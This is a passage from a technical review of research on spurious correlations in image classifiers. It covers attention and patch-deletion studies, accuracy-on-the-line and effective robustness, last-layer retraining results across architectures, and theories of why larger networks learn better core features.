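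To measure attention on objects, they used a mapping method that they consider more accurate than rollout. Among the most strongly attended parts of the image, the share of attention on the object was more than 25 percentage points higher with inhibition than with standard attention. They then froze the networks and trained a new final layer on Waterbirds:

| Waterbirds accuracy | ViT-S, standard | ViT-S, differential | ViT-S, inhibited | DeiT-S, standard | DeiT-S, inhibited |
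|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.2% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Landbird on water | 87.0% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 81.6% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 89.6% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% |

For ViT-S, inhibition raised accuracy by about 2 points in both minority groups and changed the majority groups little, as one would expect if the classifier relied less on the background. For DeiT-S, only one of the minority groups improved. Worst-group accuracy for ViT-S rose by 2.2 points, or about 14 of the group's 642 test images. These figures are averages of three runs, given without the spread between runs. A large change in where the network attends therefore came with at most a small change in worst-group accuracy.

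*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares five kinds of attention. It tests only artificial fog on small image collections, with one run per setting, although its full title mentions spurious correlations. With fog in both training and test images from CIFAR-10, a network with doubly stochastic attention reached 84.0 percent accuracy and the standard one 81.5. Doubly stochastic attention requires the weights that each patch receives to sum to 1, as well as the weights that it gives, so a few patches on the bird can't receive most of the attention from all the others. This constraint would make it a good test of the claim about global attention. If a ViT with doubly stochastic attention did as well on Waterbirds as a standard one, the pattern in the rollout maps would not be necessary for robustness.

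### Less attention on the bird, higher accuracy

*$A^2$* reports that as DINOv2 networks get larger, their last layer puts a smaller share of its attention inside the box around the bird, but their worst-group accuracy rises by about 20 points. If attention on the bird made a ViT robust, accuracy should fall as that share does. DINOv3 networks show the same decline in attention, from 76.7 percent inside the box at 21 million parameters to 57.7 percent at 6.7 billion.

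The last layer may be the wrong place to measure attention in a large network. In the largest DINOv2, attention on the bird peaks at block 32 of 40. In a version with register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any patch, the share of the class token's attention that goes to the registers then rises from 41 percent at block 32 to 55 percent at the end. The network may have collected the information about the bird by then, in which case a map of the last layer wouldn't show it.

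Attention maps are still useful for locating the bird. *$A^2$* describes a method that cuts two small crops from each image where attention is strongest and classifies the bird from those crops alone. The table compares ways of choosing the crops, with the largest DINOv2 computing the embeddings each time:

| Input to the largest DINOv2 | Waterbirds WGA |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.8% |
| Crops at random positions | 47.4% |
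| Crops at the centre | 86.3% |
| Crops chosen by its own last-layer attention | 89.9% |
| Crops chosen by the smallest DINOv2's attention | 94.4% |

Where the attention falls matters here because cropping removes the rest of the image. In normal use the whole image remains available, and the large network does well even though the attention in its last layer is less focused.

Architecture alone doesn't determine where a ViT attends. *$A^2$* also compares two CLIP models with the same design and training objective but different training data. The strongest attention fell inside the bird's bounding box in 81.5 percent of Waterbirds images for one model and in 17.2 percent for the other.

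### Removing patches to test their effect

Removing a patch gives more direct evidence of its effect on the prediction than an attention weight does. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. A ViT accepts sequences of any length, so they could delete a patch's vector (its token) without painting over part of the image. They deleted each of the 196 tokens in turn and recorded the fall in the network's confidence in the correct class:

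$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

One of their scores divides the largest fall from a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from a token inside it. A score above 1 means the most influential token is outside the box.

The study compared three networks with the same architecture but different pretraining. On 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for supervised training, 0.35 for DINO (an earlier method of the same kind as DINOv2) and 0.68 for a network pretrained to fill in masked patches. The most influential token was therefore usually on the object, but how much a network relied on the surroundings depended on its pretraining. Scores were much higher for some classes with tiny objects, such as ping-pong balls and pucks, and in some images the most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

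A bounding box is only a rough guide to the core feature, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Removing one token at a time can also miss reliance on a large background. If water fills 300 patches, deleting one leaves 299 with the same information, so each may seem unimportant even if the water as a whole determines the prediction. The test is better suited to small cues such as watermarks. On Waterbirds, deleting all the background tokens together would be more informative.

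CLIP models also seem to respond strongly to backgrounds. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) ranks image patches by their similarity to text and finds that background patches rank above the bird in all four Waterbirds groups. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the person, the object ranks above the background. Methods that discard low-ranking patches to save computation could therefore discard the bird and keep the background.

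### Training networks to use the object

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports clear gains from training ViTs to ignore backgrounds, which suggests that they had not already learned to do so. The method uses a language model to list the typical parts of each class, such as a bird's wings and beak, and a segmentation model to find those parts in 1,500 ImageNet images. It then fine-tunes each network so that its relevance map, which traces the output score back to regions of the image, is high on those parts and low elsewhere. A second loss term keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones.

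They also included the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2. The table shows how well each network's relevance map overlapped with the true outline of the object, and its accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A for classes left out of the fine-tuning:

| Network | Overlap before | Overlap after | ImageNet-A before | ImageNet-A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 62.9% | 68.2% | 17.2% | 25.4% |
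| DINOv2 | 60.4% | 70.8% | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| DeiT-III | 60.5% | 72.9% | 21.0% | 28.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 62.6% | 74.2% | 22.7% | 31.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the map for the convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2, matched the object about as well as the transformers' maps did, and fine-tuning improved the match about as much. Elisha and colleagues had to adapt the mapping method for ConvNeXt-V2, so small differences in overlap mean little. But the results provide no evidence that self-attention makes a network better at finding the object, or that only transformers rely on the surroundings.

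For ViT-B, most of the gain depended on penalizing relevance outside the listed parts. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1 to 24.1 percent with the full method, but only to 19.1 percent without that penalty. This suggests that the original ViT-B relied on the surroundings of objects enough to hurt its accuracy. The size of the effect is uncertain because ImageNet-A accuracy for the same network and method ranges from 24.1 to 27.8 percent across the paper's tables. ImageNet-A is also difficult for reasons other than misleading backgrounds, and the main experiments don't measure worst-group accuracy.

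A stricter approach hides the background from the classifier. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj et al. (2025) train one ViT to select regions and a second to classify the image from those regions alone. They warn that a selector trained only to help classification can favour spurious regions that predict the label, so they add losses that encourage it to find consistent parts of the object. In tests reported in *$A^2$*, this method reached 96.1 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a ViT-B. Accuracy fell from 100 percent on the most centred birds to 81.8 percent on the least centred, which suggests the selector had partly learned where birds usually appear. Each of those subsets contains only 1 percent of the test set, or about 58 images, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

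## Whether the gains simply follow in-distribution accuracy

Larger and newer networks also tend to be more accurate on in-distribution test images, so their higher worst-group accuracy may be part of a general improvement that has little to do with spurious features. In that case, in-distribution accuracy should predict worst-group accuracy, and knowing a network's size or architecture should not improve the prediction.

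### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model's accuracy on data like its training set predicts its accuracy on data that differ from it. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and measured each one's accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data and on shifted data, such as photographs that someone else had collected later. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

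For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variance across 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, regularization or training time only moved it along the line.

The line is straightest after a probit transformation of both accuracies. The probit $\Phi^{-1}(x)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $x$. It stretches the scale near 100 percent, where further gains are hard to make. A rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 0.25, and a rise from 97 to 99 percent as 0.45. Accuracy on the line then means that, across models,

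$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in-distribution}})$$

Under some shifts, models did not all fall on one such line. Models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50 to 95 percent on tissue images from a new hospital. On photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from random weights.

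Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simple setting. Two classes are Gaussian clouds with centres at $\pm\mu$ and noise $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. The shift changes these to

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

where $\Delta$ is a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$, the two probit accuracies lie near a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

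Waterbirds violates the condition on $\Delta$ because the shift to its minority groups reverses the correlation between background and label that helps the classifier on the training data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect worst-group accuracy to lie on a line.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already argued that comparisons of robustness should account for ordinary accuracy. In their example, one network scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent on the shifted one, while another scores 90 and 76 percent. The second is slightly better on shifted data but loses 14 points to the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

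They define effective robustness as a model's distance above the fitted line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from a standard accuracy of $x$. On the probit scale, $\beta(x) = \Phi(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(x))$. Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has a shape similar to the probit's.

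Among their 204 ImageNet networks, changing the architecture did not make a network substantially more robust than its standard accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above its predicted robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below.

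Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S did much better on ImageNet-A than a ResNet-50 with equal ImageNet accuracy. However, ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which puts any ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while among more accurate networks, scores rose rapidly with accuracy. The gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 therefore overstates the transformer's advantage at equal accuracy.

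### 236 networks on four datasets

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues tested the same idea under spurious correlation. They fine-tuned 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour, and 40 on each of FMOW and CXR-14. FMOW, the satellite collection mentioned earlier, has 62 classes of building and land use, and its groups are world regions. In CXR-14, the task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest drain, which is the spurious feature.

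For each network, they compared in-distribution accuracy with base WGA, and then with DFR WGA:

| Dataset | Networks | Base WGA | DFR WGA | DFR WGA of ResNet-50 | Best DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | Not entirely linear | Linear | 91.1% | 97.2% (ConvNeXt Large) |
| CelebA | 78 | Not entirely linear | Linear | 89.4% | 92.2% (ConvNeXt Large) |
| FMOW | 40 | Linear | Linear | 41.6% | 50.6% (ConvNeXt Small) |
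| CXR-14 | 40 | Roughly linear | Not clearly linear | – | – |

On the first three datasets, the networks with the best in-distribution accuracy also had the best DFR WGA. This fits the idea that whatever makes a network accurate in general also helps it encode the core feature.

In-distribution accuracy predicted base WGA less well. On Waterbirds, many networks had a base WGA near 20 percent, and among these, base WGA had little relation to accuracy. On CelebA, the relationship no longer held among the best networks, which had base WGAs between 40 and 50 percent. A ResNet-101 had the highest base WGA, 51 percent, although its in-distribution accuracy was only 95.45 percent, compared with 96.2 for ConvNeXt XLarge. But this is the highest of 78 scores on a test group of only 180 blond men, so chance could explain a lead of a few points.

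The small size of that group also matters for the best DFR score on CelebA, where ConvNeXt Large's 2.8-point lead over ResNet-50 amounts to five people if blond men are still the worst group after retraining. The 9-point gain on FMOW is more substantial. ConvNeXt Small was also well ahead of the previous best published result of 47.6 percent, though last-layer retraining had the advantage of using validation images from later years than the training set.

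FMOW also poses a different kind of problem from Waterbirds. Some regions are rare in its training data (Africa makes up 2 percent), but they don't reverse a correlation that holds elsewhere. Miller and colleagues had already found that a linear fit explained 98.4 percent of the variance on this dataset when they scored each model on its worst region. The linear trend on FMOW is therefore weak evidence about what happens on Waterbirds.

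The X-ray dataset has no healthy patients with a chest drain, so it cannot provide a balanced set for retraining. Izmailov and colleagues instead refitted the final layer on all the validation images, which often brought little improvement. The lack of a linear trend with in-distribution accuracy on this dataset may be due to this weaker version of the method.

### Ranking networks by their average accuracy

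The ViT and BiT results that Ghosal and colleagues published show how far average accuracy can predict worst-group accuracy, and where it fails. Fitting a probit line to their three BiT-M networks on Waterbirds gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{WGA}) = -0.40 + 0.76\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{average accuracy})$$

The table compares this line with the published figures. The last column is an estimate of each network's accuracy outside its worst group.

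| Network | Average | WGA | WGA predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 84.2% | +5.1 | 97.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | 96.3% | 85.5% | 83.1% | +2.4 | 97.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 94.9% | 80.5% | 80.0% | +0.5 | 96.7% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 94.1% | 77.5% | 78.3% | −0.8 | 96.1% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 92.1% | 75.1% | 74.8% | +0.3 | 94.2% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 89.5% | 71.7% | 70.9% | +0.7 | 91.8% |
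| BiT-S-R50x1 | 86.3% | 63.5% | 66.6% | −3.1 | 89.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 85.9% | 44.6% | 66.1% | −21.5 | 91.1% |

The six networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k (the first six rows) have the same ranking by average accuracy and by WGA. ViT-B/16 has a WGA 8.8 points higher than BiT-M-R50x3 but is only about 5 points above the line, so its higher average accuracy accounts for part of its lead. The remaining 5 points are uncertain because the line is based on three networks, all less accurate than ViT-B/16.

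The prediction fails for the ImageNet-1k networks in the last two rows. Their averages differ by 0.4 points, while their WGAs differ by 19.

On CelebA, a network with higher average accuracy can have lower WGA. BiT-M-R50x3 had higher average accuracy than ViT-S/16 (97.31 percent versus 96.26) but lower WGA (89.80 percent versus 91.50). This is weaker evidence than the Waterbirds case, because the WGA gap is about as large as the spread between ViT-S/16 runs.

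### An average that contains the worst group

Average accuracy and WGA agree partly because the average includes the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training images but 11 percent of the test images. If a network's accuracy on this group falls by 10 points and nothing else changes, its plain average over the test images falls by 1.1 points, while an average weighted by the training proportions falls by only 0.1 points.

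The averages that Ghosal and colleagues report seem to be plain ones, as mentioned earlier. Taking the worst group out of a plain average removes the overlap:

$$\text{accuracy on the other three groups} = \frac{\text{average} - 0.112 \times \text{WGA}}{0.888}$$

The formula assumes that the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, which is true for these networks. Each landbird group makes up 39 percent of the test images, so if one of them were the worst group, the other groups would need an accuracy above 100 percent.

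This changes two comparisons in the table. ViT-B/16 and ViT-S/16 are equally accurate on the other three groups, so all of the difference between their averages comes from the worst group. DeiT-B/16 is about 2 points more accurate than BiT-S-R50x1 outside the worst group, although its plain average is lower. The ranking of the ImageNet-21k networks stays the same, except that the two ViTs are now tied.

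The sweep by Izmailov and colleagues largely avoids this problem on Waterbirds because they weighted the average by the training proportions. CelebA needs no such correction because blond men make up about 1 percent of both its training and validation sets.

In the X-ray results, some of the roughly linear relation between overall and worst-group performance is built into the measures. Izmailov and colleagues scored those networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. Their overall AUC compares all the patients with a collapsed lung to those without one, so it is a weighted average of the AUC for patients with a drain and the AUC for patients without. The worst-group AUC is the lower of these two. Both have substantial weight in the average, since 204 of the 504 validation images of a collapsed lung show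 no drain.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, set out the same arithmetic for a general case. Suppose the majority makes up 90 percent of the in-distribution data and half of the shifted data:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{in-distribution}} = 0.9\,M + 0.1\,m, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} = 0.5\,M + 0.5\,m$$

where $M$ and $m$ are accuracy on the majority and the minority. If $M$ and $m$ varied independently across models and by equal amounts, the two averages would still have a correlation of 0.78. Plotting $m$ against $M$ directly avoids this.

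### Where the line bends or reverses

Liang and colleagues made such plots for six datasets, training 500 models per dataset with different pretrained architectures, learning rates and training times. The probit scale made the relation linear on the three datasets where some groups were merely rare, but the points still followed a curve on the three with a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds.

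They then varied the strength of the spurious correlation in a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping the number of images and the size of each class fixed. A stronger correlation made the relation between majority and minority accuracy more curved. On part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Beyond a turning point, the two accuracies rose together.

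The score model used earlier can produce both trends. The table starts from one invented network and changes either $b$, the pull of the background, or $\mu$, the clarity of the bird signal:

| | $\mu$ | $b$ | In-distribution accuracy | Base WGA | Accuracy in every group, one threshold per background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 1.5 | 0.5 | 97.0% | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Stronger use of the background | 1.5 | 1.0 | 97.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
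| Clearer bird signal | 2.0 | 0.5 | 99.1% | 93.3% | 97.7% |

Both changes raise in-distribution accuracy but have opposite effects on base WGA. Base WGA will therefore follow accuracy only if the networks differ mainly in how clearly they separate the birds.

Better separation also makes the background less useful. For balanced classes with a 95 percent correlation, the value of $b$ that gives the highest in-distribution accuracy is

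$$b^* = \frac{\ln 19}{2\mu}$$

The background weight that maximizes in-distribution accuracy, relative to the weight on the bird, falls from 0.98 at $\mu = 1.5$ to 0.74 at $\mu = 2$. Between two networks with these optimal weights, in-distribution accuracy would rise from 97.9 to 99.2 percent and base WGA from 70 to 90 percent. A network that encodes the bird better can therefore rely less on the background even if its training never penalizes that reliance. Real networks may not reach this optimum, since they can also memorize the training images whose background doesn't match the bird.

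Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend on Waterbirds in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They trained models with five methods, including ordinary training and class balancing, using ten random seeds for each, and measured accuracy after every epoch. The epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was usually not the epoch with the best accuracy on shifted data. The same trade-off appeared when they compared methods.

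They attribute its absence from earlier studies to the choice of models. On the tissue images, they retrained only the final layer of pretrained networks, for one to ten epochs. Within most of these networks, accuracy on the new hospital fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. This pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs.

These results are compatible with the DFR line that Izmailov and colleagues found. That sweep compared different pretrained networks under one set of training settings, while Teney and colleagues tracked networks during training. Izmailov and colleagues report that DFR WGA on all four datasets was close to its best after five epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when further training lowered base WGA. In the tissue experiment, the features never changed. Both findings suggest that the trade-off during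 training lies mostly in the final layer.

In another example, a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA without weight decay had the lowest base WGA of all the settings, about 5 points below the best, but the highest DFR WGA.

In-distribution accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between pretrained networks if last-layer retraining will follow, but a poor one for deciding when to stop training a network that will be used as it is.

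Later work questions how much one can infer about spurious correlations from accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show a line because their shifted data don't contain a harmful change in a spurious correlation. This criticism doesn't apply to Waterbirds, whose minority groups contain such a change. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, report that averaging over very different examples can also produce the line. They searched the shifted data in widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets in which the line doesn't hold.

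*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data, together with features irrelevant to the label, can make in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. It also proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under these conditions. Waterbirds has some labelling errors, but the DFR line still appeared there.

### Size and architecture at equal accuracy

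Izmailov and colleagues saw the same trend for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and Liang and colleagues found that different architectures fell on the same curve. If architecture had a large effect of its own, each architecture's points would form a separate band. The scatter could still hide a difference of a few percentage points.

A regression could estimate such a difference. For network $i$ with in-distribution accuracy $A_i$, DFR WGA $W_i$ and $P_i$ parameters, let $T_i$ be 1 for a transformer and 0 for a convolutional network:

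$$\Phi^{-1}(W_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\Phi^{-1}(A_i) + \beta_2\log P_i + \beta_3 T_i + \text{error}_i$$

If size and architecture mattered only through accuracy, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would be close to zero. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only the relation with accuracy, so their published lines don't give these two numbers.

The mix of networks in the sweep would make the estimates uncertain. The 78 networks range from AlexNet, an early convolutional network with poor accuracy, to ConvNeXt XLarge. A range this wide can produce a high correlation even if accuracy barely predicts the order of the best ten. Many of the networks also belong to the same families and share pretraining data, so they provide less evidence than 78 independent networks would. Some of the transformers trained badly under the common settings, which could lower both accuracy and DFR WGA and make the correlation look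 stronger.

Size could still help even if the estimates were close to zero. Suppose larger networks encode the bird better, and this raises both in-distribution accuracy and DFR WGA. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would then hide this benefit. Both improvements would come from the better features, so the higher accuracy wouldn't be the cause of the higher DFR WGA. Raising accuracy in another way, such as by relying more on the background, might not improve DFR WGA at all.

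The sentence-pair task MultiNLI provides a small test of size against accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of DeBERTa, a later transformer for text with a revised form of attention:

| Network | In-distribution accuracy | Base WGA | DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
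| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Within each family, the larger network did better on all three measures. But DeBERTa-Base was well ahead of BERT-Large despite being smaller. In-distribution accuracy, unlike size, puts all four networks in the same order as DFR WGA. The two families differ in pretraining as well as architecture, so DeBERTa-Base's lead can't be credited to its attention mechanism alone.

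## Where the better core features of larger networks come from

In the 2022 comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, large networks such as ConvNeXt Large had the best worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining (DFR WGA). That score measures the features a network has after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show when the network learned them. Large networks may start with better features from pretraining, or they may learn more from the few minority examples in the fine-tuning data. They may also have enough capacity to retain rare patterns that a small network overwrites.

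### Features from pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues also applied last-layer retraining to pretrained networks without first fine-tuning them on the target dataset, so only the new final layer learned from that dataset's images.

| Network and dataset | DFR WGA before fine-tuning | DFR WGA after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet-1k), Waterbirds | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large (ImageNet-22k), Waterbirds | 94.0% | 94.3% |
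| ConvNeXt XLarge (ImageNet-22k), CelebA | 88.3% | 92.2% (best of all networks) |

On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large gained 0.3 points from fine-tuning, or about two images in a test group of 642. Its lead over ResNet-50 was 5.8 points before fine-tuning and only 1.4 afterwards. The larger network's advantage therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning reduced it. (The ConvNeXt Large that reached 97.2 percent seems to be another version, with further training on ImageNet-1k.)

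These two networks differ in pretraining data as well as size. ConvNeXt Large was pretrained on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), which includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so it had already learned to recognize them from labelled photographs. Its high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a network learns to recognize birds when the background also predicts the label. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

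Pretraining doesn't need labels to help, however. In a separate comparison of ResNet-50s, three methods that pretrain on ImageNet-1k without labels did nearly as well as pretraining with labels. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and on the satellite images of FMOW, and somewhat worse on CelebA.

Fine-tuning matters more on the other datasets. On CelebA, FMOW and the CXR-14 chest X-rays, every network had better core features after training on the target data. Satellite images and X-rays look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so pretraining provides less of what the task needs. On CelebA, though, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 had a DFR WGA of 89.4 percent, and the ConvNeXt XLarge that had never trained on the dataset came within about a point of it, a difference of two of the 180 blond men in the test set.

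Training on correlated data doesn't necessarily strengthen the spurious feature in the representation. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks during fine-tuning, although it helps predict hair colour in the training data. On Waterbirds and FMOW, there was no consistent trend in how easily the spurious feature could be decoded.

The best evidence on the effect of size alone is still the test of frozen ResNets by LaBonte and colleagues. It suggests that larger networks learn better bird features from the same pretraining data, although embedding length may also explain part of the result.

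### Learning from a few minority examples

An experiment by Ghosal and colleagues bears on the second explanation. They removed up to 90 percent of the training images of waterbirds on land, leaving as few as five. ViT-S/16 was more robust to this removal than the convolutional BiT-M-R50x1.

This experiment can't show whether larger networks learn more from rare examples. The two networks are nearly the same size but have different architectures and fine-tuning settings, and ViT-S/16 started with a worst-group accuracy (WGA) about 10 points higher. One could test the effect of size by removing the same images from the training data of the Tiny, Small and Base versions of one model family.

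Removing these images also strengthens the correlation. On land backgrounds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 in the full training set and by about 700 to 1 when five waterbirds remain. A classifier that treats the bird and the background as independent evidence and weighs both correctly would then predict "waterbird" on land only if the bird's appearance favoured that label by more than 700 to 1, instead of 62 to 1. WGA could therefore fall sharply even if the network encoded the bird as well as before. Shrinking all four groups by the same factor would reduce the number of exceptions without changing the correlation.

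When Kirichenko and colleagues removed minority examples from the training data, accuracy on grey backgrounds didn't fall, which suggests that these examples have little effect on the features. If this also holds for larger networks, learning more from minority examples could raise the networks' base WGA but wouldn't explain their higher DFR WGA.

Networks take longer to fit minority examples, which go against the spurious correlation. For ViT-S/16, Ghosal and colleagues found that the average training loss was near zero after 20 epochs, while the loss on minority examples levelled off only after 40. With the full dataset and 512 images per update, each update includes about six images of waterbirds on land on average. When only five such images are left in the training set, one appears about every second update, and the network must retain what it learns from that image through the updates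 in between.

### Capacity and rare patterns

Larger networks may be better at keeping what they learn from rare examples. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* with a simple network that learns several regression tasks at once. A shared layer of width $N$ reduces the input to $N$ numbers, and a separate output layer for each task makes a prediction from those numbers.

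Let $\pi_k$ be the share of the data that belongs to task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ the fall in that task's error when the shared layer captures its $j$-th feature. The overall training loss then falls by

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

The best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the largest $u_{k,j}$. Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare task 5 percent, and the $j$-th feature of each has $\lambda_j = 1/j^2$. Then $u_{k,j}$ is 0.950, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038 for the common task's first five features, and 0.050 for the rare task's first feature. The best network of width 4 keeps four of the common task's features and none of the rare task's. At width 5, it also keeps the rare task's first feature.

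Huang and colleagues also explain how a narrow network loses rare features during training. They prove that the gradient $G_F$ from the common tasks, which determines how strongly those tasks change the shared layer, satisfies

$$\lVert G_F\rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F}$$

Here $\delta_F$ is the part of the common tasks that the shared layer doesn't yet capture, and $\lambda_1$ is the value of their most valuable feature. A wide network can bring $\delta_F$ close to zero, after which the common tasks hardly change its weights. In a narrow network $\delta_F$ stays large, and updates from the common tasks can overwrite a rare feature before the next rare example arrives.

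In a test of this, networks received no examples of a rare task for a fixed number of steps, 1,280 in one case, and then received all the missed examples in one large batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next one. Wide networks kept more of it and could build on it.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. They reserved half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so a model couldn't succeed just by memorizing the training examples.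 Only the larger models learned the infrequent tasks, and their representations contained more of the features the tasks required.

For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, it was 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text often disturbed the neurons involved. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it was almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. Part of this difference arises because unrelated directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions.

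### Two features that predict the same label

The experiments of Huang and colleagues don't include a spurious correlation, and their theory doesn't directly apply to one. Each of their regression tasks has its own features and output layer, so learning a common task leaves the error on a rare one unchanged. On Waterbirds, the background and the bird predict the same label through the same output. Once the network fits most images by their background, those images produce little gradient for learning about the bird. A weak gradient protects a rare task in their setting, but here it would slow the learning of the core feature. The bird is also not rare, since every image contains one, and only the combination of a bird with the wrong background is rare.

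Other theoretical work describes this competition. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network whose core feature is the XOR of two inputs, meaning that the label depends on whether they agree. In this analysis, the simpler spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that a simpler spurious feature makes the network learn the core feature more slowly, and that the network can keep the spurious feature after it has learned the core one.

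*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on correlated data with networks trained on clean data. Early layers contribute mostly to encoding the spurious feature, and late layers mostly to forgetting the core feature. This is compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that DFR WGA was better after fine-tuning, because correlated data can improve on the pretrained features and still teach the core feature less well than clean data would.

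Interference may therefore be more relevant to pretraining than to fine-tuning. ImageNet contains many kinds of objects, and the differences between two seabirds matter for only a small share of the images. A larger network may have room for such details after learning the more common distinctions. This would explain why larger ResNets learn better bird features from the same photographs, but it is a conjecture. The experiments on interference used regression tasks and text and did not test whether features learned from images transfer to a new task.

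### When extra width leaves the features unchanged

More capacity helps a network learn features only if training changes its features. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, where $\phi$ is the activation function and the output weights $v_i$ are +1 or −1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n^a}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x)$$

Suppose training has to change the output by 1 and does so by changing every unit's response by the same amount $\delta$, in whichever direction helps. The total change is $n^{1-a}\delta$, so each unit must change by

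$$\delta = n^{a-1}$$

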